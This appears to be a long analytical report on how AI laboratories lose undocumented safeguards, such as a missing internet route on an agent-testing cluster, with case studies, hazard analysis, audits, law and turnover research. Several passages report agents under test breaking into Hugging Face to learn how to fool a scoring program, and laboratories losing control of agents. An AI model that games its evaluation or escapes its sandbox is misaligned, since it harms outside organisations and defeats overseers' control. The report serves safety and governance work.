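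Engineers often quote a rule for dealing with a setting that has no recorded reason. It comes from a 1929 essay by the English writer G. K. Chesterton, which Muehlenberg (2022) reprints at length in *On Chesterton's Fence*. A reformer finds a fence across a road and wants to remove it because he sees no use for it. A wiser reformer refuses to let him until he can explain what the fence is for. Chesterton reasoned that "the gate or fence did not grow there", so someone must have had a reason for building it. Chen and Barolak apply the rule to inherited infrastructure whose creators are long gone. They advise engineers to learn its purpose first, then make the change if it still seems right, or write down what they learned if it doesn't.

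Chesterton's rule suits the forty websites that a researcher deleted from a data list, because she had a reason and a colleague could ask for it. It fits the missing route badly. An engineer who adds a route does not think she is removing anything. If she does ask why it was missing, she learns that the speed tests downloaded nothing and so did not need it. Chesterton allowed people to remove a thing whose purpose had lapsed, so she could follow his rule and still connect the agents to the internet. The missing route was, in effect, a safeguard that nobody had planned, so she would do better to ask what it prevents today.

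Applied strictly, Chesterton's rule would also keep a setting forever if nobody could find the reason for it. Chen and Barolak call the result a "haunted graveyard", a part of the code that people avoid out of fear. By contrast, the columnist who writes as Kode Vicious in Communications of the ACM enjoys deleting unused code, since the team can always recover it from the saved history. This is right for code whose absence does no lasting damage, but wrong for a safeguard. Restoring OpenSSL's missing line did not make the weak keys safe, and closing an internet route does not undo what an agent did while it was open.

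A rough comparison helps here. Suppose that keeping an unexplained setting will cost K in total, and that removing it has a probability p of causing harm worth H. Removal makes sense if

p × H < K

With a cost of $20,000 and a possible harm of $5 million, the break-even probability is 0.4%. Nobody can estimate the probability that precisely for a setting they don't understand, but the comparison still shows that the size of the possible harm matters most. An engineer can reasonably delete an unexplained setting that only affects how a chart looks, but should be far more reluctant on a machine that runs agents. There she might spend a fixed time looking for the reason, then try the change on a copy of the system and check what it makes possible. Running the ordinary tests isn't enough, because they only show that nothing they cover depends on the setting.

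### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, partly because its makers had kept a function that no longer had a purpose. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movements. Ariane 5 used practically the same system as its predecessor, Ariane 4, with much the same software.

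Part of that software aligned the unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that, if someone halted the countdown in its final seconds, the crew could restart without realigning the unit, which took at least 45 minutes. Engineers had asked for this feature more than ten years earlier, and it had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it. The board presumed the programme kept it because people thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

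The rocket then failed in four steps:

1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4.
2. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the alignment function tried to convert a number related to that speed into a 16-bit format, which can hold nothing above 32,767. The number was too large.
3. Nothing in the code handled this error, so the backup unit shut itself down. The active unit, running identical software, did the same about 0.05 seconds later.
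4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

The engineers' analysis found seven variables at risk of such errors, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80%, reasoning that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no reference to this justification in the source code. Several project partners had agreed to it, but the mass of documentation had unintentionally "essentially obscured" it from outside reviewers.

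Ariane 4 gained speed slowly enough to keep the number within range. Its flight path would have been chosen for other reasons, so its role as a safeguard went unrecorded. Ariane 5's designers removed that safeguard when they built a rocket that gained speed faster.

The Ariane 5 failure supports Nygard's advice to keep reasons next to the code. A comment beside the three variables, such as "safe on Ariane 4's trajectory", would have given the Ariane 5 team something specific to check. The board praised the programme's documents for their completeness, so more documentation would not have helped much. The failure is weaker evidence for keeping the original staff. The board found that when the designers decided against protecting the variable that caused the failure, nobody fully understood what values it might take after lift-off, so the designers might have given a later team the same false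 assurance. The board did not blame staff departures. It put more emphasis on testing, because a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. The partners had agreed to leave that data out of the unit's specification.

The board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and check it against the equipment's limits. It also recommended that they give justification documents the same attention as code, and that reviewers from outside the project judge the substance of the arguments rather than confirm that a check had taken place. Following these recommendations means looking for unstated assumptions, which goes further than recording the known ones.

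### What a good handover could involve

Naur's compiler case suggests a partial answer to the problem of safeguards that nobody knows about. The original programmers had not predicted the second group's patches, but they recognised the damage as soon as they saw the patches. Someone who could never list all of a system's safeguards may still object to a particular change. A handover can therefore include showing the departing person a series of possible changes and asking which ones they object to.

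Suppose Dana Reyes is leaving the agent-testing team and nobody has written record 47 yet. Her manager first assigns every known safeguard a new owner and a deputy, and writes both names beside the setting in the configuration file. Each owner approves changes to the safeguard and is responsible for its tests. The deputy is needed because an expert who alone knows something is what Chen and Barolak call a single point of failure. The company keeps Dana's name on a safeguard until her successor has accepted it, so that no safeguard is without an owner when her account closes.

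Dana and her successor then walk through the running system together. For each machine and connection, the successor explains what he thinks it is for and what would happen without it, and Dana corrects him. They also compare the cluster with the laboratory's other clusters, since a missing setting is easy to overlook in one cluster viewed alone. Naur thought this kind of teaching should cover the limits of what a program handles in the real world, which here would include what the agents cannot reach.

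For the next few weeks they respond to alarms together. The successor handles each problem while Dana watches, because Naur held that newcomers learn mainly by doing the work under guidance. When an agent's connection fails, Dana can explain why, or discover that she doesn't know. A short overlap will cover only the common problems. Google tells new engineers that it can take about six months to become fully productive, far longer than most notice periods.

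In the last exercise, the successor lists the changes he would make to simplify the cluster, including additions that would make it match the others, and Dana says which would do harm and why. One item is adding the standard internet route, which this cluster lacks. Dana has never thought of the missing route as a protection, but she knows what the agents do and sees at once that they could then get online. They document this in record 47 that afternoon. When neither of them is sure about a change, they try it on a copy of the cluster without agents and check what the copy can reach that it couldn't before.

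This routine combines existing advice but appears to be untested as a whole. Dana can judge only the changes on the list, and she may approve a dangerous one, which would make the next engineer more confident. Fogbank's original makers would also have failed the exercise, because they did not know that their product needed the impurity. A laboratory cannot hold a handover if it cuts off an employee's access on the day she resigns to join a competitor, so teams would do better to run the removal exercise once a year with people who are staying.

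### Ownership of safeguards at AI laboratories

AI laboratories' publications on ownership mostly cover who is responsible for risks, not for individual safeguards. In its safety framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) says it designates "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing identified risks and watching for critical incidents. The framework's main risks are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The owner of the loss-of-control risk has good reason to care about a sandbox's network but may never have seen its routing table.

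The framework borrows terminology from the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the Code agree to define who is responsible for managing the most serious risks at every level of the organisation, in whatever way suits their structure. The Code presumes that an arrangement is sufficient if, among other things, executives who run the relevant business, such as a head of research, own these risks and assign narrower responsibilities to the managers of particular research areas or products. It also requires companies to give the people responsible enough staff, money and computing power, and "access to information and knowledge". NIST, the US standards agency, asks for less. Its risk management framework says that organisations should document roles and responsibilities and make them clear to everyone involved.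 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

A company could extend the Code's chain of responsibility to individual settings, but the Code does not require this. The Code's documentation rules have a similar gap. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their safety measures for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and must keep track of the key decisions in their risk management, but they need not compile those decisions in one place until the EU's AI Office asks for them. That may be enough for a regulator, but an engineer who takes over a cluster needs the reasons behind its settings before she changes anything, while the people who know those reasons can still explain them.

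## The case for outside audits and hazard analysis

Dana Reyes and her successor can protect the missing route only after one of them notices that it matters. Safety engineers in older industries, such as aviation and chemicals, prefer not to rely on someone noticing. They start from a harm, work out what must be true to prevent it, and have someone outside the team check that it is true. They want an outsider because the people who run a system get used to its condition and are under pressure to make it faster and cheaper.

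### Rasmussen's account of drift

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) described daily work as movement within three boundaries. Past the first, the organisation goes bankrupt; past the second, staff have more work than they can manage; and past the third, an accident may happen. People constantly try small variations in how they work. Because managers push them to cut costs and they themselves look for ways to save effort, their work tends to move towards the accident boundary over time.

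Backup protections can hide this movement, because weakening one of several overlapping defences has no visible effect. Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on which defences people in other departments have already weakened. One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable had each made decisions that contributed to the accident, and none of them could see the whole situation. Rasmussen thought that if a safety measure had prevented the final mistake, some other mistake would probably have caused an accident later.

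Rasmussen's evidence comes largely from investigations of major accidents, which can't show how many organisations under the same pressure never had one. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. The simulation shows that his account is coherent, but it is not evidence about real companies. Still, the account fits the speed-testing cluster well, because reusing idle machines saves money and making all clusters alike saves effort.

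Rasmussen considered widening the safety margin, which people tend to adapt to and use up, and campaigning for safety, which works only as long as the campaign lasts. He preferred to identify the boundary explicitly and make it visible to the people working near it. On the cluster, someone would first have to discover that the boundary exists.

### A short STPA of the speed-testing cluster

Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25 accidents, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method for complex systems. Many older methods identify parts that might fail, while STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of rental cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the ferry's motion triggered the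 device, and nobody could drive them off at the other end.

The method has four steps, which are easy to try on the cluster after the agents have arrived.

In step 1, the analyst identifies losses, hazards and constraints. A *loss* is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The analyst negates each hazard to get a *constraint*, which is an invariant in the sense used above.

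- Loss: an agent damages another organisation's computers.
- Hazard: an agent under test can reach a machine outside the laboratory.
- Constraint 1: no agent under test can reach a machine outside the laboratory.
- Constraint 2: if an agent does reach one, the laboratory must detect this and cut the connection before the agent does damage.

In step 2, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who can change what and what information comes back to them. A platform team edits the network configuration of every cluster. A testing team starts and stops the agents, and the agents run commands. The platform team can see whether machines are working and jobs are finishing, but not what kind of jobs they are.

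In step 3, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions by considering four ways each action could lead to a hazard. The action here is adding a route to the internet.

| Possibility | Result on this cluster |
|---|---|
| The team adds the route | Hazard, if agents are running |
| The team does not add the route | No hazard |
| The team adds it too early, too late or in the wrong order | Hazard, if the agents were due to move elsewhere first |
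| The team stops too soon or continues too long | Hazard, if a temporary route stays open after agents restart |

In step 4, the analyst identifies loss scenarios by asking why a sensible engineer would do any of these things. The platform team would add the route to the cluster because its description still lists it as a speed-testing machine, and nothing in the team's daily work shows otherwise. Or an engineer might add a route only to the package server without knowing that the server is online.

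The second row of the table identifies the offline condition. The safe state is to have no route, so the analyst has reason to ask what currently maintains it. The analyst finds nothing in the firewall rules or sandbox settings that does, which leaves only the explanation that nobody ever added a route. The team can then write a decision record, name an owner and set up a test. Leveson and Thomas advise against building a particular solution into a constraint. That advice helps here because "no agent can reach an outside machine" also covers the indirect path through the package server, which "no internet route" does not.

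This example is easy because its author knew the answer in advance. The analysis also depended on someone knowing that agents were now running on the cluster and realizing that they might attack other computers. An analyst who studied the cluster while it was running speed tests would have put no agents in the control structure, and would rightly have considered the missing route unimportant.

Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every cause the others found and many more, at much lower cost. They developed STPA and teach it, so this claim needs support from people with less at stake.

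### STECA, STPA and FRAM on a laboratory's coding agent

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a model of a generic AI laboratory whose staff use an AI agent to write internal code. They built the model from public material, mainly laboratories' safety frameworks and risk reports, along with current regulation. They assumed that the laboratory already had sandboxes, monitoring and human code review, and asked what could still go wrong.

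*Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis* (STECA) takes a description of how an organisation is supposed to work and looks for missing parts, such as an action that nobody is responsible for. Laboratories don't publish such a description, so the researchers compiled one. They found about 50 points to question:

- Four actions had no named person or team to carry them out, including pausing a model and reporting an incident to the regulator.
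- The sources described four protections in some detail, among them sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but did not say who writes and updates the rules behind them.
- A named executive could allow a model's internal use before a full audit, but the sources named nobody with the matching power to restrict its use.

The second finding is the most relevant to configuration. Code reviewers judge one change at a time, so if nobody is responsible for a sandbox's rules as a whole, nobody checks the combined effect of a year of reasonable changes. The companies may have such a person and not have said so publicly.

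The researchers used STPA to identify eight hazards. In one scenario, the safety staff stop a dangerous agent too late because the approval procedure is slow or the warning is waiting in a queue. A language model drafted about 250 scenarios, and another instance sorted them into about 30 types. In one type, information exists but does not appear in the view people normally use. The platform team has the same problem on the cluster.

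The third method, the *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM), looks for harm that arises from ordinary variation in people's work when nothing has failed. It produced four patterns:

- Several controls loosen together, because the same team sets them all under the same pressure for speed.
- A new model replaces an old one overnight, but the monitoring still suits the old one.
- Agents write so much of the code, tests and documentation that their own habits become the standard for judging their work.
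- Reviewers read an agent's explanation along with its code, and tend to check whether the code matches the explanation.

The first pattern is close to what Rasmussen described. One example is a team that removes monitoring rules because the rules have never caught anything real. Such a rule may be useless, or it may guard against something rare, and the team can't tell which from the rule's record so far.

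Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that public material describes how people are supposed to work, whereas FRAM is designed for observing what they actually do. They did not confirm that any of the patterns occurs at a real company, and they declined to rank the dangers because they had no data on frequency. Other analysts could reasonably have drawn a different model. FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job well, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its controls.

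For unrecorded safeguards, the study's main limitation is that its model treats a sandbox as a single mechanism, so it cannot show whether these methods would find one missing route in a real network. The researchers also discarded a pattern about control infrastructure degrading over time because it amounted to standard software quality management. That was reasonable for a short paper, but the excluded category could easily include the loss of a safeguard during routine maintenance.

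### How an audit works

A hazard analysis produces a list of conditions that must hold. An audit checks whether they do. For the cluster, it would go roughly like this:

1. **Control objective.** The auditor and the laboratory agree on what the control should achieve: "No agent under test can reach a machine outside the laboratory."
2. **Evidence.** The auditor decides what would demonstrate this. A written policy is weak evidence, and the network file is better. Best of all is a series of attempted connections from inside the cluster, including attempts through other servers.
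3. **Sampling.** If there are too many systems or changes to examine, the auditor selects some of them, preferably at random and without letting the laboratory choose.
4. **Exceptions.** The auditor records every case in which the control did not work, and asks whether it was an isolated slip or a sign of something wider.
5. **Follow-up.** The laboratory assigns each exception to someone with a deadline, and the auditor returns to test the repair.

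Sampling is good at finding bad habits and poor at finding single faults. Suppose that engineers skip the required approval for 2% of several thousand network changes. A random sample of 150 changes has a 95% chance of including at least one of these:

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95

Suppose that one cluster out of 200 has an internet route it should not have. A sample of 25 clusters has only a one in eight chance of including it, and the auditor would have to examine 190 for a 95% chance. A connection test takes little effort, so it makes sense to run it on all 200.

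Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, once the runs had finished. After the incidents described earlier, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. According to Anthropic, this search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automatic warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use. An auditor should therefore review some of the warnings that staff have closed, as well as the open ones.

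Failure to follow up on an audit can be catastrophic. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) describes the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India, which released a deadly gas in 1984. An audit two years earlier had noted most of the problems that led directly to the accident, including leaking valves and unreliable gauges, but Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone corrected them. At some point the plant's staff also switched off the unit that kept the chemical cool and raised the threshold of the temperature alarm to match. Raising the threshold was a configuration change, and it removed the chance of an early warning.

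### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, the main laws on advanced AI require companies to assess dangers, publish their plans and report serious incidents, but these laws affect configuration only indirectly.

In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. Its signatories must evaluate and reduce the most serious risks, as well as meet the ownership and documentation duties described in the previous section. A laboratory could meet these duties with a general description of its sandboxes.

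California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). As Carlucci and colleagues describe it, developers must publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also summarise these internal risks every quarter, report safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if the threat is imminent), and protect employees who raise concerns.

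The duty to assess internal use applies most closely to the running example. But a laboratory could truthfully write in its summary that it tests agents on isolated machines even if nobody there knew what isolated them. If an engineer added the route a week later, the statement would become false and nobody would realise.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, and the state opened its registration website on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) sets out the law's terms. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register and publish a safety framework. All developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, and the state's public records law does not cover these reports. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for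 later ones.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would not qualify on that ground. The disappearance of a safeguard would not qualify until something much worse followed.

On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new state research centre will also independently assess advanced AI systems and help review the frameworks that companies file, according to the Chinese-language report by 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. If its researchers can inspect real systems, they may learn much more than they would from the frameworks alone. Illinois has its own law, which takes effect in 2027.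 AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Carlucci and colleagues also want regulators to ask for regular operating figures, such as how long staff take to act on an alarm and the number and age of sandbox exceptions. Companies would publish summaries and show the full data to an auditor in confidence, so that attackers could not use it. These figures would reveal drift in the safeguards a laboratory knows about, but they would not show the missing route, because nobody ever granted an exception for it.

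### What outside reviewers have seen

Most outside reviews of laboratories' internal systems so far have taken place after an incident and on terms the company agreed to. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The groups received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and could talk to staff.

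Even with this limited access, the reviewers concluded that the agents could already produce the test answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Many people had assumed that the agents broke in to steal the answers. But 7 July was the day evaluations resumed on the rebuilt package server. The review could explain what the agents did that week, but it was not designed to explain the earlier choices that had given them a path to the internet.

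METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. The first term is eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Preparing for an outside audit can itself lead a company to find problems it had missed. Anthropic's staff found the transcripts that revealed the fourth incident while gathering material for METR, before METR had reported anything.

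Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, doubt that such arrangements are enough. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported in October on a briefing they gave in Washington. Chan said that models inside the laboratories often have not gone through much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He suggested that this might have contributed to recent incidents but didn't name any. The companies partly confirm his account. OpenAI has said that it intentionally left its usual safeguards off during the test that led to the break-in, and Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring and filters that protect public versions.

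Switching the filters off makes sense because a test can't show what a model can do if a filter stops it from trying. But safety then depends more on the network configuration. A missing route is one of several protections for a public model, but it may be the only one for an experimental model.

California has gone beyond asking for access and has sued OpenAI. Its attorney general announced an investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September, and filed the suit on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment without proper oversight", and misled the public about its precautions. The state is suing under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It is asking the court to stop the alleged practices, order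 the surrender of any resulting profits, and make each defendant pay $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law.

California's complaint against OpenAI, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), alleges that the company told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents under test, but had made only 27 of them public. No court has ruled on the allegation, and the totals may depend on what each side counts as losing control. If the figures are right, the investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did, which bears directly on the value of outside access.

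A lawsuit comes after the harm, and the risk of one could also lead a cautious lawyer to advise against commissioning a frank hazard analysis. A complaint that a company ignored warning signs is easier to prove if the company wrote them down. This effect is speculative, and a company that found and fixed a danger should be in a better position in court than one that never looked. Letting auditors work in confidence, as Carlucci and colleagues suggest, would reduce the problem somewhat.

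### Listed controls and fixed dates

Critics of audits say that auditors check only the controls on a list, and only on certain days. Both complaints apply to the cluster. An auditor working from the laboratory's list would test passwords, approvals and backups, and pass the cluster without mentioning the route to the internet. If auditors tested for internet access once a year, a route that appeared at a random time would stay open for an average of six months before they found it.

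Once a control is on the list, the laboratory can check it automatically every night, and the auditor can examine a year of results instead of a single day's. Anthropic now requires its outside evaluators to verify that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation.

Defenders answer the complaint about lists with hazard analysis, which derives the list from the harms to be prevented and so can include conditions that nobody in the laboratory had thought of as controls. The short STPA above shows that this is possible in principle. Hazard analysis also keeps the work manageable, because the analyst starts with a few hazards instead of thousands of settings. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with no more than about seven to ten hazards.

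But a hazard analysis can also go out of date. Leveson proposes that analysts write down the assumptions on which a system's safety depends, and name in advance the changes that should make people check them again. One such change for the cluster would be a new team taking over the machines. Since nobody can foresee every change, she also wants people to keep checking the assumptions while the system is running. She advises analysts to include any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's life, without estimating how likely that is. The assumption that the route is missing would qualify, because an engineer could add one at some point.

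An outside analyst may think of harms that the staff have stopped noticing, but still has to learn from the staff what each machine is for. An analyst who interviewed the testing team would hear about the agents within minutes, but one who relied on the cluster's one-page description would assume the machine was for measuring speed and leave the agents out of the analysis.

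## Whether staff departures cost safeguards

Once everyone on the testing team has left a laboratory, an analyst can no longer ask them what runs on the cluster. People who want to keep experienced staff and people who want to put everything in code disagree about how much a laboratory loses when a member of that team leaves. If the knowledge that matters is in people's heads, as Naur argued, failures should become more common after departures, even at a laboratory that keeps all its configuration in files and checks it against rules. If the files and rules hold what matters, departures should not make failures more common.

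Staff departures can cause a laboratory to lose a safeguard only if somebody there understood it, as the researcher understood the deletion of forty websites from the data list. Nobody knew what the cluster's missing route did, so a laboratory could lose the safeguard it provided even if no employee ever left.

The closest evidence comes from studies of ordinary software, which count defects or abandoned files rather than lost safeguards. These studies are still relevant to the disagreement because the programmers kept their code and its history in repositories. If departures harmed that software anyway, the written code was not enough to prevent the harm.

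### Defects after a departure

In 2010 Audris Mockus studied a large telecommunications system at Avaya, comparing recent organisational changes around each part of the code with the chance that customers would report a defect in it. Aranda (2011) summarises the results in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*. Code was more likely to have defects if developers had recently left. An influx of newcomers made no apparent difference, perhaps because they started with simple tasks. Mockus's measures of organisational change, which covered more than departures, accounted for over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, but the complexity of the code mattered more.

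Avaya was laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing at the time, so the departures may have coincided with rushed transfers or low morale. Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, repeated the analysis on Google's Chrome browser, whose team was growing quickly. Because a directory with many developers also tends to lose more of them, they adjusted for the number of owners. A directory that loses five of its 50 owners has more leavers than one that loses two of four, but the second has lost half of the people who knew it. After this adjustment, directories with more leavers had fewer defects, and so did directories with more joiners. The researchers called this result unexpected.

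Nagappan, Murphy and Basili tried to predict which of the 3,404 program files in Microsoft's Windows Vista would be failure-prone in the six months after release (*The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*). They used eight measures of the organisation behind each file, including the number of engineers who had worked on the file and since left the company. Of the files their model flagged, 86.2% were failure-prone, and it caught 84.0% of all failure-prone files. Five other models, based on measures such as code complexity or test coverage, did worse on both counts. The statistical procedure kept all eight measures, so the count of former engineers contributed to the prediction. But the accuracy figures are for all eight measures together, so they can't show how much departures matter.

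The same paper reports that an average of 31 engineers worked on each file that Vista inherited from earlier versions of Windows, and only two of them had worked on that file for Windows Server 2003, the previous version. So most people who edit an old file may be new to it even if nobody has resigned.

Newer work has weakened the evidence against turnover. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated an earlier study of five open-source projects that had linked turnover to poorer code. They extracted the projects' histories with four tools, and only one tool's data supported the original conclusion. Small technical choices caused the differences. For example, two of the tools missed Python files in one project because the file names lacked the usual extension.

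The original data also linked bug fixes to arrivals more than to departures. In four of the five projects, the parts of the code where newcomers had been most active tended to have more bug fixes for their size. The original data showed no clear link with departures in any project. The repeat analyses found one in some projects, but which ones depended on the tool. Mockus found roughly the reverse pattern, with defects associated with departures but not arrivals. *Free Open Source Communities Sustainability* (2024) studied projects in the Apache Software Foundation's incubator and found no statistical evidence that turnover raised or lowered defect density.

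Staff departures probably harm some software, for example when a company lays people off while outsourcing their work, but a general effect on defects is doubtful. However, the studies that found no harm give little support to the view that code is enough to preserve safeguards, because users report defects that get in their way but seldom notice a lost safeguard.

### Abandoned files

Other researchers have tried to measure the lost knowledge itself. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (2016), Rigby, Zhou and colleagues counted how many files people left behind at Avaya and in Chrome. They called a file abandoned once people who had left the project accounted for at least 90% of it. They then adapted a method banks use to estimate the loss they will exceed only 5% of the time.

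Avaya's project lost a mean of 209 files per quarter in this way, and a median of 130. In the worst 5% of quarters, it would lose at least 642 files and an average of 797, which is 3.8 times the overall mean. A manager who plans for a typical quarter would therefore be badly unprepared for one of the worst. But the figures for the worst 5% come from a curve that the researchers fitted to only eight quarters of data.

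Nassif and Robillard, in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, rebuilt the first study's method and applied it to eight open-source projects, including Chrome's. They again found many small losses and a few very large ones, some of them worse than in the first study. Abandoned files often stayed in a project for a long time.

The number of abandoned files measures a project's exposure more than its losses. A network file whose author has left still contains her settings, and any safeguard among them is fairly secure until someone takes over the file and starts to edit it. *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, a study by Rigby's team, examined who takes over such files. At Avaya, 81% of the developers who did so had at least a year's experience on the project. For Chrome the figure was 54%, and newcomers in their first three months took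 over 16% of the files. The researchers also tested an automatic way of suggesting a successor for each file. It picked the right person 34% to 48% of the time, and having successors reduced the expected loss by up to 15%.

Code review may spread knowledge without such planning. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) counts reviewers as well as authors among the people who know a file, and so finds fewer files at risk from turnover. The two camps agree on this point, because advocates of infrastructure in code already want a colleague to review every change.

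### The truck factor

A project's *truck factor* is the number of people who would have to leave, or get hit by a truck, before the project was in serious trouble. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated it for 133 popular projects on GitHub. For each developer and file, they calculated a degree of authorship:

3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

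FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number made by others. Creating a file adds as much to the score as nearly seven later changes. A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is high enough, both in absolute terms and relative to the file's top score. The program then removes developers one at a time, starting with whoever has the most files, until fewer than half the files have an author among those who remain. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

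The truck factor, the number of developers whose departure would stall a project, was one or two in 65% of the projects. When the researchers surveyed developers from 67 projects, 84% of the valid answers at least partly agreed with the main authors identified, but only 53% at least partly agreed with the truck factor itself. Rigby's simulations also suggested that simple truck factors exaggerate the potential loss. Nassif and Robillard compared real losses with random ones, and the difference suggested that heavy contributors are less likely to leave.

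*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) reports that 315 of 1,932 projects (16%) had lost all their key developers at some point. Of these, 128 (41%) survived, usually because one new person took over. A project counted as a survivor if a new developer had written enough of it to become a key developer, so the survival figure doesn't show whether the newcomer preserved the project's safeguards. Open-source developers can also come back, whereas an engineer who has joined a rival laboratory can rarely look at her old network files again. *Myth* (2024) describes research that put the chance of an open-source developer returning at 35% to 55%.

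The authorship formula also does not measure who knows about unrecorded safeguards. It could still count the engineer who created the cluster's network file as an author long after she moved on, even though she knows nothing about the agents. The people who do know about them may never have edited that file.

### Turnover at the AI laboratories

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) and the data company Zeki have published figures for the main laboratories. SignalFire checked which people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the results for four companies. Nolan (2026) reported Zeki's newer figures in August, in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, using public information,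 so it may have missed some.

| Company | Still employed after two years | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | Not given |

If people leave at a steady rate, retention of 80% over two years means about 11% leave each year, and 67% means about 18%. SignalFire (2026) puts yearly turnover among engineers at 12 large technology companies at about 9%. The comparison is loose because the figures for the laboratories cover recent hires in all kinds of jobs.

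By OpenAI's figure, if only one new hire understands a safeguard, there is a one in three chance that nobody who understands it will remain after two years. If a deputy also understands it, the chance falls to about one in nine, provided that the two people leave independently, which they often don't. In August 2026, four senior researchers left Google together to found the company Discovery Loop, and Zeki's founder told Nolan that people who leave to start something tend to take friends with them.

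Growth may matter more than departures, because a new owner who never met the previous one is in much the same position whether that person resigned or still works at the company. If Anthropic's research and engineering staff grows by 152% in a year, 100 people become 252, and at least 60% of them have been there for less than a year. At OpenAI's growth rate the share is at least 49%, and at DeepMind's it is at least 21%. Anthropic has the best retention of the three, but also the largest share of staff who were not there when last year's decisions were made. These are average growth rates, so the latest year may differ.

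Retention figures also leave out transfers. In *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies and collected 41 cases of a team losing someone's knowledge. He sorted the cases by whether the departure was permanent or temporary, sudden or expected, and complete or partial. A move within the company could amount to a complete departure. One developer described former colleagues who had moved to another project and were too busy to answer questions.

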